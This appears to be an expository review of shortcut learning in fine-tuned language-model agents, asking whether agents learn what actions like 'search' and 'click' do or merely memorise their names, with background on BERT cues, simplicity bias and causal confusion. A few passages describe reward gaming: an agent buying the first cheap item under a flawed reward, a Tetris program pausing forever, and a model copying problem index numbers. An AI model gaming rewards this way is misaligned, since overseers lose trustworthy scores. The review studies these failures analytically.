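# Shortcut learning in fine-tuned language-model agents: action names versus their meaning

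## Language-model agents and the names of their actions

A language-model agent uses a large language model, a system that produces text piece by piece, to carry out a task that takes several steps. At each step, the model writes the name of an action, such as `search` or `click`, along with any details the action needs. A program carries out the action and returns the result as text, and the model then writes the next action. Developers train many of these agents to imitate recorded runs, in which each action always has the same name.

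Online shopping is a simple case. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a simulated store with 1.18 million products from Amazon and 12,087 written requests for an agent to fulfil. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) includes a prompt for this store (the text an agent reads before it starts) and a sample run. In the prompt, an action takes the form `search[keywords]` or `click[value]`. In the sample run, the request is for a 6.76-ounce bottle of the perfume L'eau d'Issey for under $100. The agent first writes a `search` call with the perfume's name, the size and the price limit in the brackets. The program takes the word before the bracket as the operation and the text inside as its input, runs the query and returns a page of ten products. The agent then uses `click` three times, on the code of a bottle that costs $64.98, on the 6.76-ounce option, and on Buy Now, which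 ends the task.

The store then scores the purchase between 0 and 1. Suppose the request names $n$ attributes (such as "long lasting") and options (such as a size), and the purchased product has $m$ of them. Let $b$ be 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 if it is not. In simplified notation, the score that Yao and colleagues defined is

$$r = q \cdot \frac{m + b}{n + 1}$$

The denominator is the highest value the numerator can reach. The factor $q$ lowers the score when the agent buys the wrong kind of product. If a request specifies one attribute, one option and a price limit, an agent that buys the right perfume within the limit but in the wrong size scores two thirds.

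The formula does not include the agent's words. A programmer could make the store accept `find` and `press` instead of `search` and `click` without changing the products, pages or scoring. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* by putting a layer of code between the agent and the store that shows the agent new names and translates its calls back into the old ones. The names had already varied, since Yao and colleagues' paper uses `choose` where the later prompt uses `click`.

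| What the store does | Name in the paper by Yao and colleagues | Name in the prompt by Liu and colleagues | New names from Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a query and returns a page of results | `search` | `search` | `find`, `query`, `z1` |
| Follows a button or link on the current page | `choose` | `click` | `press`, `select`, `z2` |

An agent that shops well after training may have learned what searching and clicking do, or it may have learned which string to write on which kind of page. Both can lead to the same purchases and the same score as long as the action names stay the same, so the score alone isn't enough to tell which one the agent learned.

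### Actions, names and interfaces

The *model* is the trained network alone. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. The *agent* is the model together with its prompt and the loop that feeds results back to it. The *environment* is the program the agent acts on, such as the store, and an *observation* is the text it returns after a call. Researchers usually describe the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, which has states, actions, a rule that determines what state follows each action, a reward, and observations that reveal only part of the state. In WebShop, the state includes the page on display, which the agent can read, and the product attributes used in scoring, which it cannot see in that form.

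An *action* is what the program does, and its *name* is the string an agent must write to make the program do it. When the actions are software tools, the name is also called a "tool name". A short name can trigger many steps. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) presents a household game in which an agent finds, cleans, heats and puts away objects by typing commands. The game has a text version and a version with a simulated robot. In the robot version, a single `goto` starts a path planner, which converts the command into a series of forward steps and left or right turns.

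The same name can also invoke different actions in different environments. In the renamed shop, `press` follows a link, but in WebArena, a web-browsing environment, it simulates a key combination such as Ctrl+V, according to the prompt printed in *AgentGym* (Xi, Ding and colleagues, 2024).

For each action, an environment's prompt can supply a name, a *description* of what the action does, and a *call format*, the pattern that a valid call must follow. Together these make up the *interface*. The interface is especially detailed in SciWorld, a text game that *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced for elementary-school science experiments. In the AgentGym prompt for this game, the format `pick up OBJ` comes with the description "move an object to the inventory", and every other command has a similar line. The WebShop prompt explains much less. It mentions a search action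 and buttons to click, and otherwise relies on the reader's knowledge of online shops. The household prompt lists the commands available at the start, such as `go to drawer 1` and `inventory`, but doesn't describe their effects. When descriptions are this thin, an action's ordinary English name provides much of the agent's information about what the action does.

Environments also handle faulty calls differently. Liu and colleagues distinguish an *invalid format*, where the output breaks the required pattern, from an *invalid action*, where the output follows the pattern but the environment does not allow the action. If an agent writes `press[Buy Now]` in a store that accepts only `search` and `click`, that is an invalid action, and nothing is bought even if the agent chose the right button.

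A *trajectory* is the record of one run, with observations and actions in order:

$$\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_L)$$

The perfume purchase is a trajectory with four actions. In most of the recordings discussed here, the agent also writes a "thought" before an action, which is a sentence or two of reasoning about what to do next.

### Training on recorded runs

*Supervised fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on examples of the output its developers want. In *trajectory-SFT*, the examples are recorded trajectories, usually from a stronger model. *AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical procedure. The researchers collected 35,341 task instructions from six environments, including WebShop and ALFWorld. OpenAI's GPT-4 served as the *teacher* and generated most of the trajectories. It was given a task description and one worked example, then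 wrote thoughts and actions until it reached the goal or the length limit. The researchers kept only trajectories that earned the full reward of 1, except in a difficult web-browsing environment, where a reward of two thirds was enough. This left 1,866 trajectories, including 351 of the 1,485 for WebShop.

The *student* then learns to reproduce the teacher's output. It reads a recorded run up to some point and assigns a probability to the token that comes next. Let $c_t$ be everything that precedes the teacher's output at step $t$: the prompt, the request, and all earlier thoughts, actions and observations. Let $w_{t,1}, \ldots, w_{t,n_t}$ be the tokens the teacher wrote at that step, and let $p_\theta$ be the student's probabilities, which depend on its adjustable parameters $\theta$. Over a set $D$ of recorded runs, training reduces the *negative log-likelihood*

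$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau \in D} \sum_{t} \sum_{j=1}^{n_t} \log p_\theta\left(w_{t,j} \mid c_t, w_{t,1}, \ldots, w_{t,j-1}\right)$$

The loss sums a penalty for each token the teacher wrote, and the penalty grows as the probability the student assigned to that token falls. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps that make the recorded tokens more probable. Xi and colleagues use the same objective with the sign reversed and call it by an older name, behavioural cloning.

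If the teacher wrote `click[Buy Now]`, the loss at the position of `click` depends only on the probability the student gives that token. A student that favours `press` there has the same loss at that position as one that favours an unrelated word, provided both give `click` the same probability. Zeng and colleagues computed the loss only on the model's output, so the student receives the page that followed each call as input but is not trained to predict it.

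AgentLM is a set of models fine-tuned from the chat versions of Llama 2, Meta's open model, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One fifth of the training mixture was agent runs and the rest was ordinary conversations, because models trained on agent runs alone did worse on unfamiliar tasks. The smallest model's WebShop score rose from 4.4 to 63.6 out of 100, above the 58.6 of GPT-4, its main teacher. It probably beat GPT-4 partly because its training data included only successful agent runs.

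Part of such a gain comes from very basic skills. Zeng and colleagues sorted the errors of the original Llama 2 models in three of the environments and found that most were elementary, such as invalid actions or endless repetition. AgentLM made far fewer of these errors. The researchers took this as a sign that Llama 2 already had much of the ability and that training had activated it. It also means that a model can gain many points by learning to write calls that the environment accepts, which depends partly on the action names.

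*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains an agent on its own attempts. The environment scores each run, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more probable. The aim is to maximise the expected reward $\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}[r(\tau)]$, the average score over the agent's own runs. The agent does not have to match a teacher's string, but a call can earn reward only if it uses a name the environment accepts. Developers often use RL after imitation. Yao and colleagues first trained a shopping agent on human runs and then applied RL, which raised its average score from 59.9 to 62.4. Xi and colleagues used a method between imitation and RL. Over four rounds, their agent attempted the tasks, and they trained it on its fully successful runs together with the original recordings.

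### Benchmarks and the interface they share with training

Most of the evidence on renamed actions comes from two collections of environments, AgentBench and AgentGym. AgentBench has eight environments, including a Linux terminal, a database, a card game, ALFWorld and WebShop, and Liu and colleagues used it to compare 27 models. AgentLM's training runs come from six of the eight, so AgentBench is a natural test for those models. AgentGym has 14 environments with 89 types of task, and it includes two sets of recorded runs for training, one of 6,130 and one of 14,485. Training on the smaller set raised the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2's WebShop score from 0.5 to 66.5, and training on the larger set raised it to 73.5.

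ALFWorld and SciWorld appear in both lines of work and require longer runs than the shop does. ALFWorld has six types of household task, such as heating an object and putting it in a given place, with 3,553 tasks for training. SciWorld has ten connected locations, 30 types of task and 25 general actions, which combine with its objects into about 200,000 possible commands at each step. In one task, the agent must find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. It picks up the fork, wires it into a circuit with a battery and a light bulb, checks whether the bulb is on, and puts the fork in a blue or a green box depending on the result.

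Both games include test situations absent from training. ALFWorld has 134 "unseen" test tasks in rooms with new layouts. SciWorld reserves particular substances, animals and plants for testing, and varies the starting place and the contents of the rooms. The commands stay the same in both games, so an agent in an unfamiliar kitchen still types `goto` and `heat`.

Training data usually also use the same interface as the test. Xi and colleagues, citing consistency, used one prompt template for human annotation, recording model runs and evaluation. The WebShop prompt in Zeng and colleagues matches the AgentBench prompt almost word for word, including `search[keywords]` and `click[value]`. Sharing an interface is sensible for comparing models fairly, but it also means that an agent is tested with the same strings it was trained on.

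Zeng and colleagues tested AgentLM in environments it had not trained on, where the commands were new. The smallest model's score rose from 5.9 to 13.7 on SciWorld but fell from 1.23 to 0.74 on WebArena. A new environment changes both the tasks and the command names, so a low score could come from either. Gu and colleagues changed the names but kept the tasks the same, and the AgentLM models lost most of their WebShop score.

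## What counts as a shortcut

An agent that has learned only which string to write on which kind of page is relying on a *shortcut*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but fails on other data where the intended rule would still work. A *decision rule* is any relation between input and output, such as the one between a picture and the category a network assigns to it.

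In one example, researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the objects to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use position instead of shape.

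Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets. The largest set contains every possible rule. Within it are the rules that fit the training data, then those that also work on new data of the same kind, and at the centre the intended rule. Each row of this table describes a rule for calling a picture a star:

| Call it a star if | Kind of rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same positions | New pictures, other positions |
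|---|---|---|---|---|
| it contains a white pixel | uninformative | fails | fails | fails |
| it is identical to a star picture from training | overfitting | works | fails | fails |
| the object is at the top right or bottom left | shortcut | works | works | fails |
| the object has the shape of a star | intended | works | works | works |

Counting white pixels would be another shortcut, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Changing the sizes of the objects would expose that rule, but moving them would not, because a test can reveal a shortcut only if it changes the cue that the shortcut relies on.

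The definition also depends on what people want. People regard shape as the point of the task, but nothing in the training pictures makes it a better basis than position. Geirhos and colleagues therefore require a fair test to have a clear intended answer, which pictures of random noise lack.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. Its shortcut was to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal marker on the scan, and make good guesses from how common pneumonia was there.

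### Word cues in the language models of 2019

Two 2019 studies showed how language models could earn high scores in a similar way. Both tested BERT, a model Google had released the year before.

The first study concerned *natural language inference*, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by using the grammar, or by checking whether every word of the second sentence appears in the first. But the word-overlap rule also predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies "The actor paid the judge", which is wrong.

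McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models learned the overlap rule because their training data rarely contradicted it. In MNLI, a standard collection with 392,702 training examples, they found 2,158 cases that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it. They then built a test called HANS from 30 sentence patterns, with 1,000 examples of each. The rule gives the right answer for only half of the patterns.

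BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, where guessing would score 50%, it scored between 95% and 99% on the examples where word overlap gives the right answer. On the examples where overlap misleads, BERT scored 16% when the second sentence rearranged words from the first, 4% when that sentence copied an unbroken stretch of words, and 16% when it copied a complete clause.

The direction of these errors is good evidence for a shortcut. BERT answered "implies" nearly every time, as the overlap rule predicts, whereas a model that simply found HANS difficult would score closer to 50% on both halves. Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MNLI and got 76% right, but they did about equally well on both halves.

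BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge it needed. Other researchers had found that it did well on a task that requires telling subjects from objects, yet it scored 0% on HANS examples that swapped the two. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples with the HANS patterns to the training data, BERT's score rose to about 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI score did not fall. When they left some patterns out of the added data, BERT still handled several of them, but it scored 0% on passive examples in which the first sentence implies the second. The added data still included many passive examples without that implication, so BERT may have learned to reject passives in general, which would be a new shortcut.

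The other study tested BERT on arguments. Each item gives a claim, a reason and two possible *warrants*, assumptions that could link the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below people with no training in the task.

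Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, traced this score to the wording of the warrants. In 64% of the items, only one of the two warrants contained the word "not", and that warrant was the right one 61% of the time. Choosing the warrant with "not" in those items and guessing in the rest would score about 57%, so BERT must have used other cues as well. The researchers found several, including common words such as "is" and "do". When they gave BERT only the warrants, without the claims and reasons needed to assess the argument, its best run still scored 71%.

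Niven and Kao then balanced the cues by adding a copy of every item with the claim reversed. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the other warrant becomes the right one. Each warrant is now right in one copy and wrong in the other, so its wording alone no longer predicts the answer. BERT's average score fell to 50%, and its best run reached 53%. They concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. This is a strong claim, but even partial comprehension should have raised the balanced score above chance.

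### Sentence structure in newer models

Larger models trained on far more text can still pick up shortcuts during fine-tuning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open model OLMo-2, in sizes from 1 to 13 billion parameters, on 21,606 facts drawn from Wikipedia. All the sentences for a given type of fact, such as the country a place belongs to or the genre of a work, had the same sequence of parts of speech. They then tested the models on the same facts in a sentence structure from another subject area.

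The models completed 92% to 94% of the facts correctly with the familiar structure but 40% to 51% with the other structure, and the largest model's accuracy fell the most. Replacing key words with their opposites made little difference as long as the structure was familiar, and the largest model still gave the expected answer 93% of the time. Replacing words with random ones of the same grammatical type reduced that rate to 13%, so structure alone was not enough to produce the expected answer when the sentence made no sense.

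It's less clear that these models had a better rule available. The wording was deliberately vague, with phrases such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so that it would not reveal the subject area. That left sentence structure as the main clue to which fact was wanted. The drop shows that the models used sentence structure, but doing so was more reasonable here than relying on word overlap was in HANS.

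Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in FlanV2, a collection of instructions that was part of OLMo-2's training data. They asked the 7-billion-parameter model to judge the sentiment of short messages and grouped the prompts by whether it answered correctly with the original wording. On reworded prompts, the model scored 0.85 in one group and 0.48 in another, but grouping the prompts this way would produce some of this gap by itself. OpenAI's GPT-4o showed a similar drop, from 0.69 to 0.36. The researchers call the GPT-4o result speculative because they could not confirm that the model had been trained on FlanV2. They did not test models trained to reason before answering.

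### Why some cues win

The overlap rule was right in most of the relevant MNLI examples, but correct grammatical rules would have been right even more often, so its accuracy does not fully explain why BERT learned it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its *availability*, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input.

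They created artificial data in which they could change each property separately. Every example belongs to a category $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and has two underlying features, a shortcut feature $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$. The predictivity of feature $i$ is the probability that its sign matches the category:

$$\rho_i = \Pr\left(y = \operatorname{sign}(z_i)\right)$$

The network doesn't receive these features directly. It receives a long list of numbers

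$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are fixed random directions and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how large each feature is in the input. Increasing $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut more available without making it right more often. The researchers compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, since some use of a shortcut can be justified when it carries real information. With a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right 85% of the time but 64 times as large, the networks relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier did. Deeper networks did so to a greater degree.

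Hermann and colleagues also derived when this preference appears in a simplified model of a wide two-layer network. If the layers are purely linear, availability makes no difference. If the network uses ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero, it relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature when

$$\alpha_s \mu_s > \alpha_c \mu_c$$

Here $\mu_i$ rises with predictivity, from about 1.04 for a feature that is right 85% of the time to 1.28 for one that is right 90% of the time. In this model, the less reliable feature is therefore preferred if it is about 1.24 times as large as the other. The condition gives which feature is preferred, but not how strongly.

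Hermann and colleagues found similar results with photographs. They trained networks to classify birds in pictures where the background often, but not always, matched the type of bird. The networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Making the background smaller or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds in front of a background that didn't match.

A cue can also be easy to use because it needs only a simple rule. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces needed to form the boundary between two categories. In one experiment, a feature that needed a single straight boundary could give 95% accuracy, while several more complex features could each give 100%. The networks scored about 95%. Scrambling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance,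 while scrambling all the complex ones had no effect. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% when the researchers removed the simple one.

Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in images that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph, always 0 with a car and 1 with a truck. The networks used the digit and ignored the photograph, although a network could reach about 95% accuracy from the photographs alone.

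Later work disputes how general this is. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) pointed out that such demonstrations used partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature. They gave a rigorous definition and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the task with digits and photographs. It analyzes the networks' top-ranked components and reports that the networks do respond to the photographs. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that the preference for simple rules depends on design choices, especially the units a network uses, and that it works very well on average.

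Researchers also disagree about which cues image networks rely on most. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that standard networks rely strongly on texture and largely ignore overall shape, so they classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) tested this by suppressing shape, texture or colour in turn, without setting one cue against another, and found that these networks relied mainly on local shape. The cue a network appears to rely on can thus depend on whether a test removes a cue or puts two cues in conflict.

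More training data does not always prevent shortcut learning. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and of the data given that rule. A complex rule takes longer to describe, so the learner adopts it only when it shortens the description of the data by more than the extra length. If a simple shortcut sometimes errs, its errors lengthen the description as examples accumulate, and at some point the learner moves to a more complex rule. If the shortcut is right in every training example, more examples of the same kind give the learner no reason to abandon it. The paper also identifies conditions in which less data is better, because it keeps the learner from picking up complex but unreliable cues.

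A language model's earlier training affects which cues are available to it. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) found in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* that the easier a feature was to extract from a model after its initial training, the more likely the model was to use it after reinforcement learning.

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 maths problems, which usually call for a Python program. They put a label resembling a web index entry before every factual question. After training, the agent searched the web on 0.9% of school maths problems without the label and on 40.1% of problems with it. Its accuracy was 84.4% without the label and 83.0% with it, so accuracy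 alone would hardly have revealed the needless searches.

Both the cue's predictivity and its availability affected how often the model searched needlessly. In one version, the cue was an instruction about the format of the answer. When it had appeared only with factual questions in training, needless searches on harder maths problems rose by about 22 percentage points. They rose by about 12 points when 80% of its appearances were with factual questions, and not at all at 70%. The cue's meaning also made a difference, since searches rose by at most 3.5 points when Yang and colleagues labelled the factual questions with headers from Python programs instead. They ran each condition only once, so the drop between 80% and 70% only roughly indicates where the effect starts.

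### Failures that resemble shortcuts

Shortcuts are one of several problems that can make a good score misleading. For example, a WebShop shopping agent with a shortcut based on action names would find the right products for requests it has never seen, as long as the store accepts `search` and `click`, but it would fail if the same store accepted only `find` and `press`.

An agent that has memorised single examples can fail even when the action names stay the same. If it has memorised the whole perfume purchase, it can type the same query and click the same product code again, but it fails when asked for a different perfume. This is overfitting in the scheme of Geirhos and colleagues. Shaib and colleagues distinguish two forms of memorisation by varying the prompt. A model that has memorised a prompt succeeds only with the exact wording, while one that has memorised a pair such as Paris and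 France gives the expected answer in any sentence structure, including those from other subject areas.

Leaked test data is a fault in the test. If the perfume request appears in both the training recordings and the test, the memorised purchase counts as a success and the score is too high. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) discusses this separately from shortcuts and cites a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which models did better on public maths tests than on equivalent private ones. Writing new requests would fix the shopping agent's test. An agent that had memorised the old requests would then score lower, but an agent with a shortcut based on action names would still pass.

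Sensitivity to wording is a broader category than shortcut learning. An agent might buy the right perfume when the request begins "I am looking for" and the wrong one when it begins "Find me". Its behaviour would then be unstable, but the cause would be unknown. Calling this a shortcut requires identifying a cue that went with success in training and showing that the errors follow it, as BERT's errors followed word overlap. Some sensitivity to wording does have such a cause, and Shaib and colleagues argue that sentence structure is one.

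The agent could also exploit a flawed reward. Suppose a programming error gave full marks for any purchase within the price limit. An agent trained by reinforcement learning might then buy the first cheap item it found and score 1 every time. Training by imitation might not avoid the problem, because Zeng and colleagues used the environments' scores to choose the training recordings. Renaming the actions might not lower this agent's score, because the agent could understand every button and still buy the wrong thing. Someone would have to compare the purchases with the requests to find the error.

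Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" broadly, to include any unintended way of doing well on a measure. One of their examples is a program that paused the game of Tetris so as never to lose. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) separates learning from a misleading cue from exploiting a flawed reward. In one experiment, the answer to each maths problem is the same as its index number, so a model can learn to copy the number. In another, the reward itself is biased. Renumbering the problems would expose a model that copies the index, whereas a model that exploits a biased reward would keep scoring well until someone corrected the reward.

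## Why demonstrations do not separate names from meanings

A shopping agent trained by imitation sees many different pages but only one list of action names. It can learn to write `click` at the right moment through either of two *policies*, which are rules that assign a probability to everything the agent could write next. An agent with the *reading policy* decides what to do, such as follow the Buy Now button, then finds the action in the prompt whose description fits and copies its name. An agent with the *lookup policy* goes straight from the situation to a remembered string. On a product page with the right size selected, it writes `click[Buy Now]`, even if the prompt lists `press` instead of `click`.

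To compare the two, split the text before each decision into the interface $i$ and the situation $s$, which is the request and everything that has happened so far. Let $g(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the teacher takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $N_i(a)$ be the name that interface $i$ gives to that action. Suppose both policies have learned $g$ perfectly. If $i_0$ is the interface in the recordings, the probabilities they assign to a name $w$ are

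$$p_{\text{read}}(w \mid i, s) = \sum_{a:\, N_i(a) = w} g(a \mid s) \qquad p_{\text{look}}(w \mid i, s) = \sum_{a:\, N_{i_0}(a) = w} g(a \mid s)$$

The only difference is that the reading policy uses the names in the current prompt and the lookup policy uses the names from training. In every recording $i = i_0$, so the two formulas give the same number. Both policies therefore have the same loss on these recordings and on any new ones with the same names.

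Information theory gives a more general version of this result. Let $W$ be the name the teacher writes, $S$ the situation and $J$ the interface. The lowest average loss that any policy can reach is the conditional entropy $H(W \mid S)$ if it uses only the situation, and $H(W \mid S, J)$ if it also uses the interface. When $J$ has the same value in every recording,

$$H(W \mid S) - H(W \mid S, J) = 0$$

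A model can therefore ignore the list of actions and still reach the best possible loss. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, propose that models do this in practice. Their "frozen-prompt" hypothesis is that a model learns to respond to the parts of the prompt that vary and to ignore the fixed parts. Their experiments with the puzzle game Sokoban support this hypothesis.

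### Four moves with changing names

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid by moving up, down, left or right. Suppose each training item lists four names and the move each one stands for, and a program randomly assigns the names to the moves for each item. Suppose also that the grid determines the correct move.

Consider a policy that knows the four listed names but ignores their meanings. Whatever the grid looks like, each name is equally likely to be the right one. If the policy gives the names probabilities $q_1, \ldots, q_4$, its average loss per decision is

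$$-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \ln q_k \;\geq\; \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

The unit is the *nat*, because the loss uses natural logarithms. The policy reaches this minimum by giving each name a probability of one quarter, and more training cannot lower it. A reading policy that gives the right name a probability of 0.99 has a loss of only 0.01, and its loss can get arbitrarily close to zero.

| Policy | Loss with fixed names | Loss with names reassigned in each item |
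|---|---|---|
| Reads which name stands for which move | can approach 0 | can approach 0 |
| Knows the four names but ignores their meanings | can approach 0 | at least 1.39 |
| Ignores the list, with names drawn from 1,000 words | can approach 0 | at least 6.91 |

The advantage of reading is smaller when the right move is uncertain. If the teacher chooses at random between two equally good moves, the reading policy's loss is at least $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so its advantage is only 0.69.

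Random names do not rule out every shortcut. If the prompt always lists the moves in the same order, a policy can copy the first name for up and the second for down without using the stated meanings. Shuffling the list would prevent this.

If only one item in ten has new names, a policy that always ignores meanings has an average loss of at least 0.14. But a mixed policy, which remembers the familiar names and reads the list only for unfamiliar ones, can still approach zero loss. It would do well under new names but fail if `up` meant down in the prompt.

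### Equal loss and underspecification

When the names are fixed, both policies have the same loss, but training may still be more likely to find one than the other. Which one it finds can depend on the starting model and on how long training continues.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind. One of their examples is an epidemic. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows at the rate

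$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. For instance, a transmission rate of 0.3 per day with 10 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a rate of 0.7 with 2 infectious days. The two fit the early counts equally well, but infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first case and below 5% in the second.

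D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the test score and the real goal. They cite a study that shows such a conflict, in which doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they thought were cancerous. A network that used the marks could score higher than one that ignored them, because the marks carried information from the doctors that the image might not. Reliance on action names is a case of underspecification. An agent that reads the names scores no lower on the usual test, and the recordings contain no case in which the familiar name and the stated meaning point to different strings.

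A conflict of this kind should push every training run towards the same fault, whereas with underspecification, runs can differ for arbitrary reasons, such as the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genes, each using a different selection of genetic variants from sets that usually occur together. The models were about equally accurate on British people, but their accuracy on other groups varied much more and was only weakly correlated with their accuracy on British people (the rank correlation was 0.135). Under a fixed interface, an action's name and its meaning always occur together, so two agents trained on the same recordings could differ in the same way. If agents from many runs all rely on names, something other than the loss must be favouring lookup.

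### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a related problem. A network learns to drive from recordings that show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking from the light, so it learns to brake only when the light is already on. In *causal confusion*, an imitator relies on a cue that accompanies the expert's action without causing it.

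The researchers reproduced the problem in the video game Pong by adding a small number to the screen that showed the previous action. The imitator that saw the number predicted held-out recordings better than the one that didn't, but scored lower when it played. The researchers also cite a driving study in which an imitator that could see the car's past positions predicted the recordings better than one that could not, but had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 versus 3.4).

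The shopping agent's demonstrations contain the string `click` both because the right step was to follow a link and because the prompt named that step `click`. The name never varied, so an imitator can ignore the prompt's naming and still match the demonstrations. The lookup policy works until someone changes the names, whereas a driving network that relies on the brake light fails as soon as it drives by itself, because its own braking now controls the light.

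De Haan and colleagues propose intervening on the possible causes, for example by switching the light on or off and asking the expert what to do. The equivalent for an agent is to change the names in the prompt and record what the teacher writes, as in the four-move example. De Haan and colleagues also suggest running the candidate policies and comparing their rewards, but that would not help in the original store, because the reading and lookup policies would earn the same reward there.

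*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes imitators that rely on the previous action in their history. A language-model agent's prompt includes its earlier calls, so after the first `click`, a policy could also copy the name from that call instead of using the list again. With new names, such an agent might do well after a correct first call but repeat an incorrect one.

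### What may favour one policy over the other

The starting model probably tends to read action names from the prompt. Developers usually fine-tune a model that already follows instructions, and if it copies the names correctly, its loss on them is low from the start and memorising them would reduce it little further. Lin and colleagues saw signs of this tendency early in training, when their models mostly used new names if the prompt stated them, but this soon declined. Penalising changes to the model's starting parameters partly preserved the behaviour. The penalty raised a Llama model's success rate from 0% to 62% when numbers replaced the names of the moves, but lowered it from 92% to 77% with the original names.

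In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found a similar decline in how much models use the rest of their prompt. They gave models questions with passages that contradicted well-known facts, such as a text implying that the capital of France is Lyon. They measured how often the answer followed the passage during instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good responses. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this rate rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. Scores on standard benchmarks kept rising long after the fall began, so they would not have revealed it.

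Goyal and colleagues tested several explanations for the decline. Removing the training examples that mentioned countries or their capitals, about 5% of the total, did not prevent it, and neither did keeping only the roughly 30% of examples that came with a context. The decline even occurred with SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which every answer appears word for word in the passage. The decline almost disappeared when the researchers removed the quarter of examples that the model could predict best without the context.

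Their explanation, derived for a one-layer transformer, has two stages. At first, the examples that require the context have the highest loss, so they dominate training and the model learns to use the context. Once their loss has fallen, the other examples have more influence on training, and the model can further reduce the loss on those by relying on what it already knows. They also show that examples that first required the context can stop requiring it during training, because the model gradually memorises answers it originally had to read.

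Fixed action names seem especially prone to this. An agent may have to read the name `click` in its first few examples, but once it has memorised the name, no later example requires reading it. This is an inference, because Goyal and colleagues studied facts and instructions, not action names.

A model that stops using its context may still be able to use it. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked models to find a sentence hidden in a long text. Most got worse after instruction tuning but improved again when the researchers removed the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model recalled 92% of the keywords with the template and 96% without it. An agent that writes old action names may likewise still be able to read new ones, which would make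 the problem easier to fix.

Longer training may favour lookup more generally. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes how small transformers that can solve a task either from examples in the prompt or from memory usually rely on the prompt first and gradually switch to memory. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) derives this switch mathematically for models with fixed features, so the switch can occur without a network developing new internal circuits.

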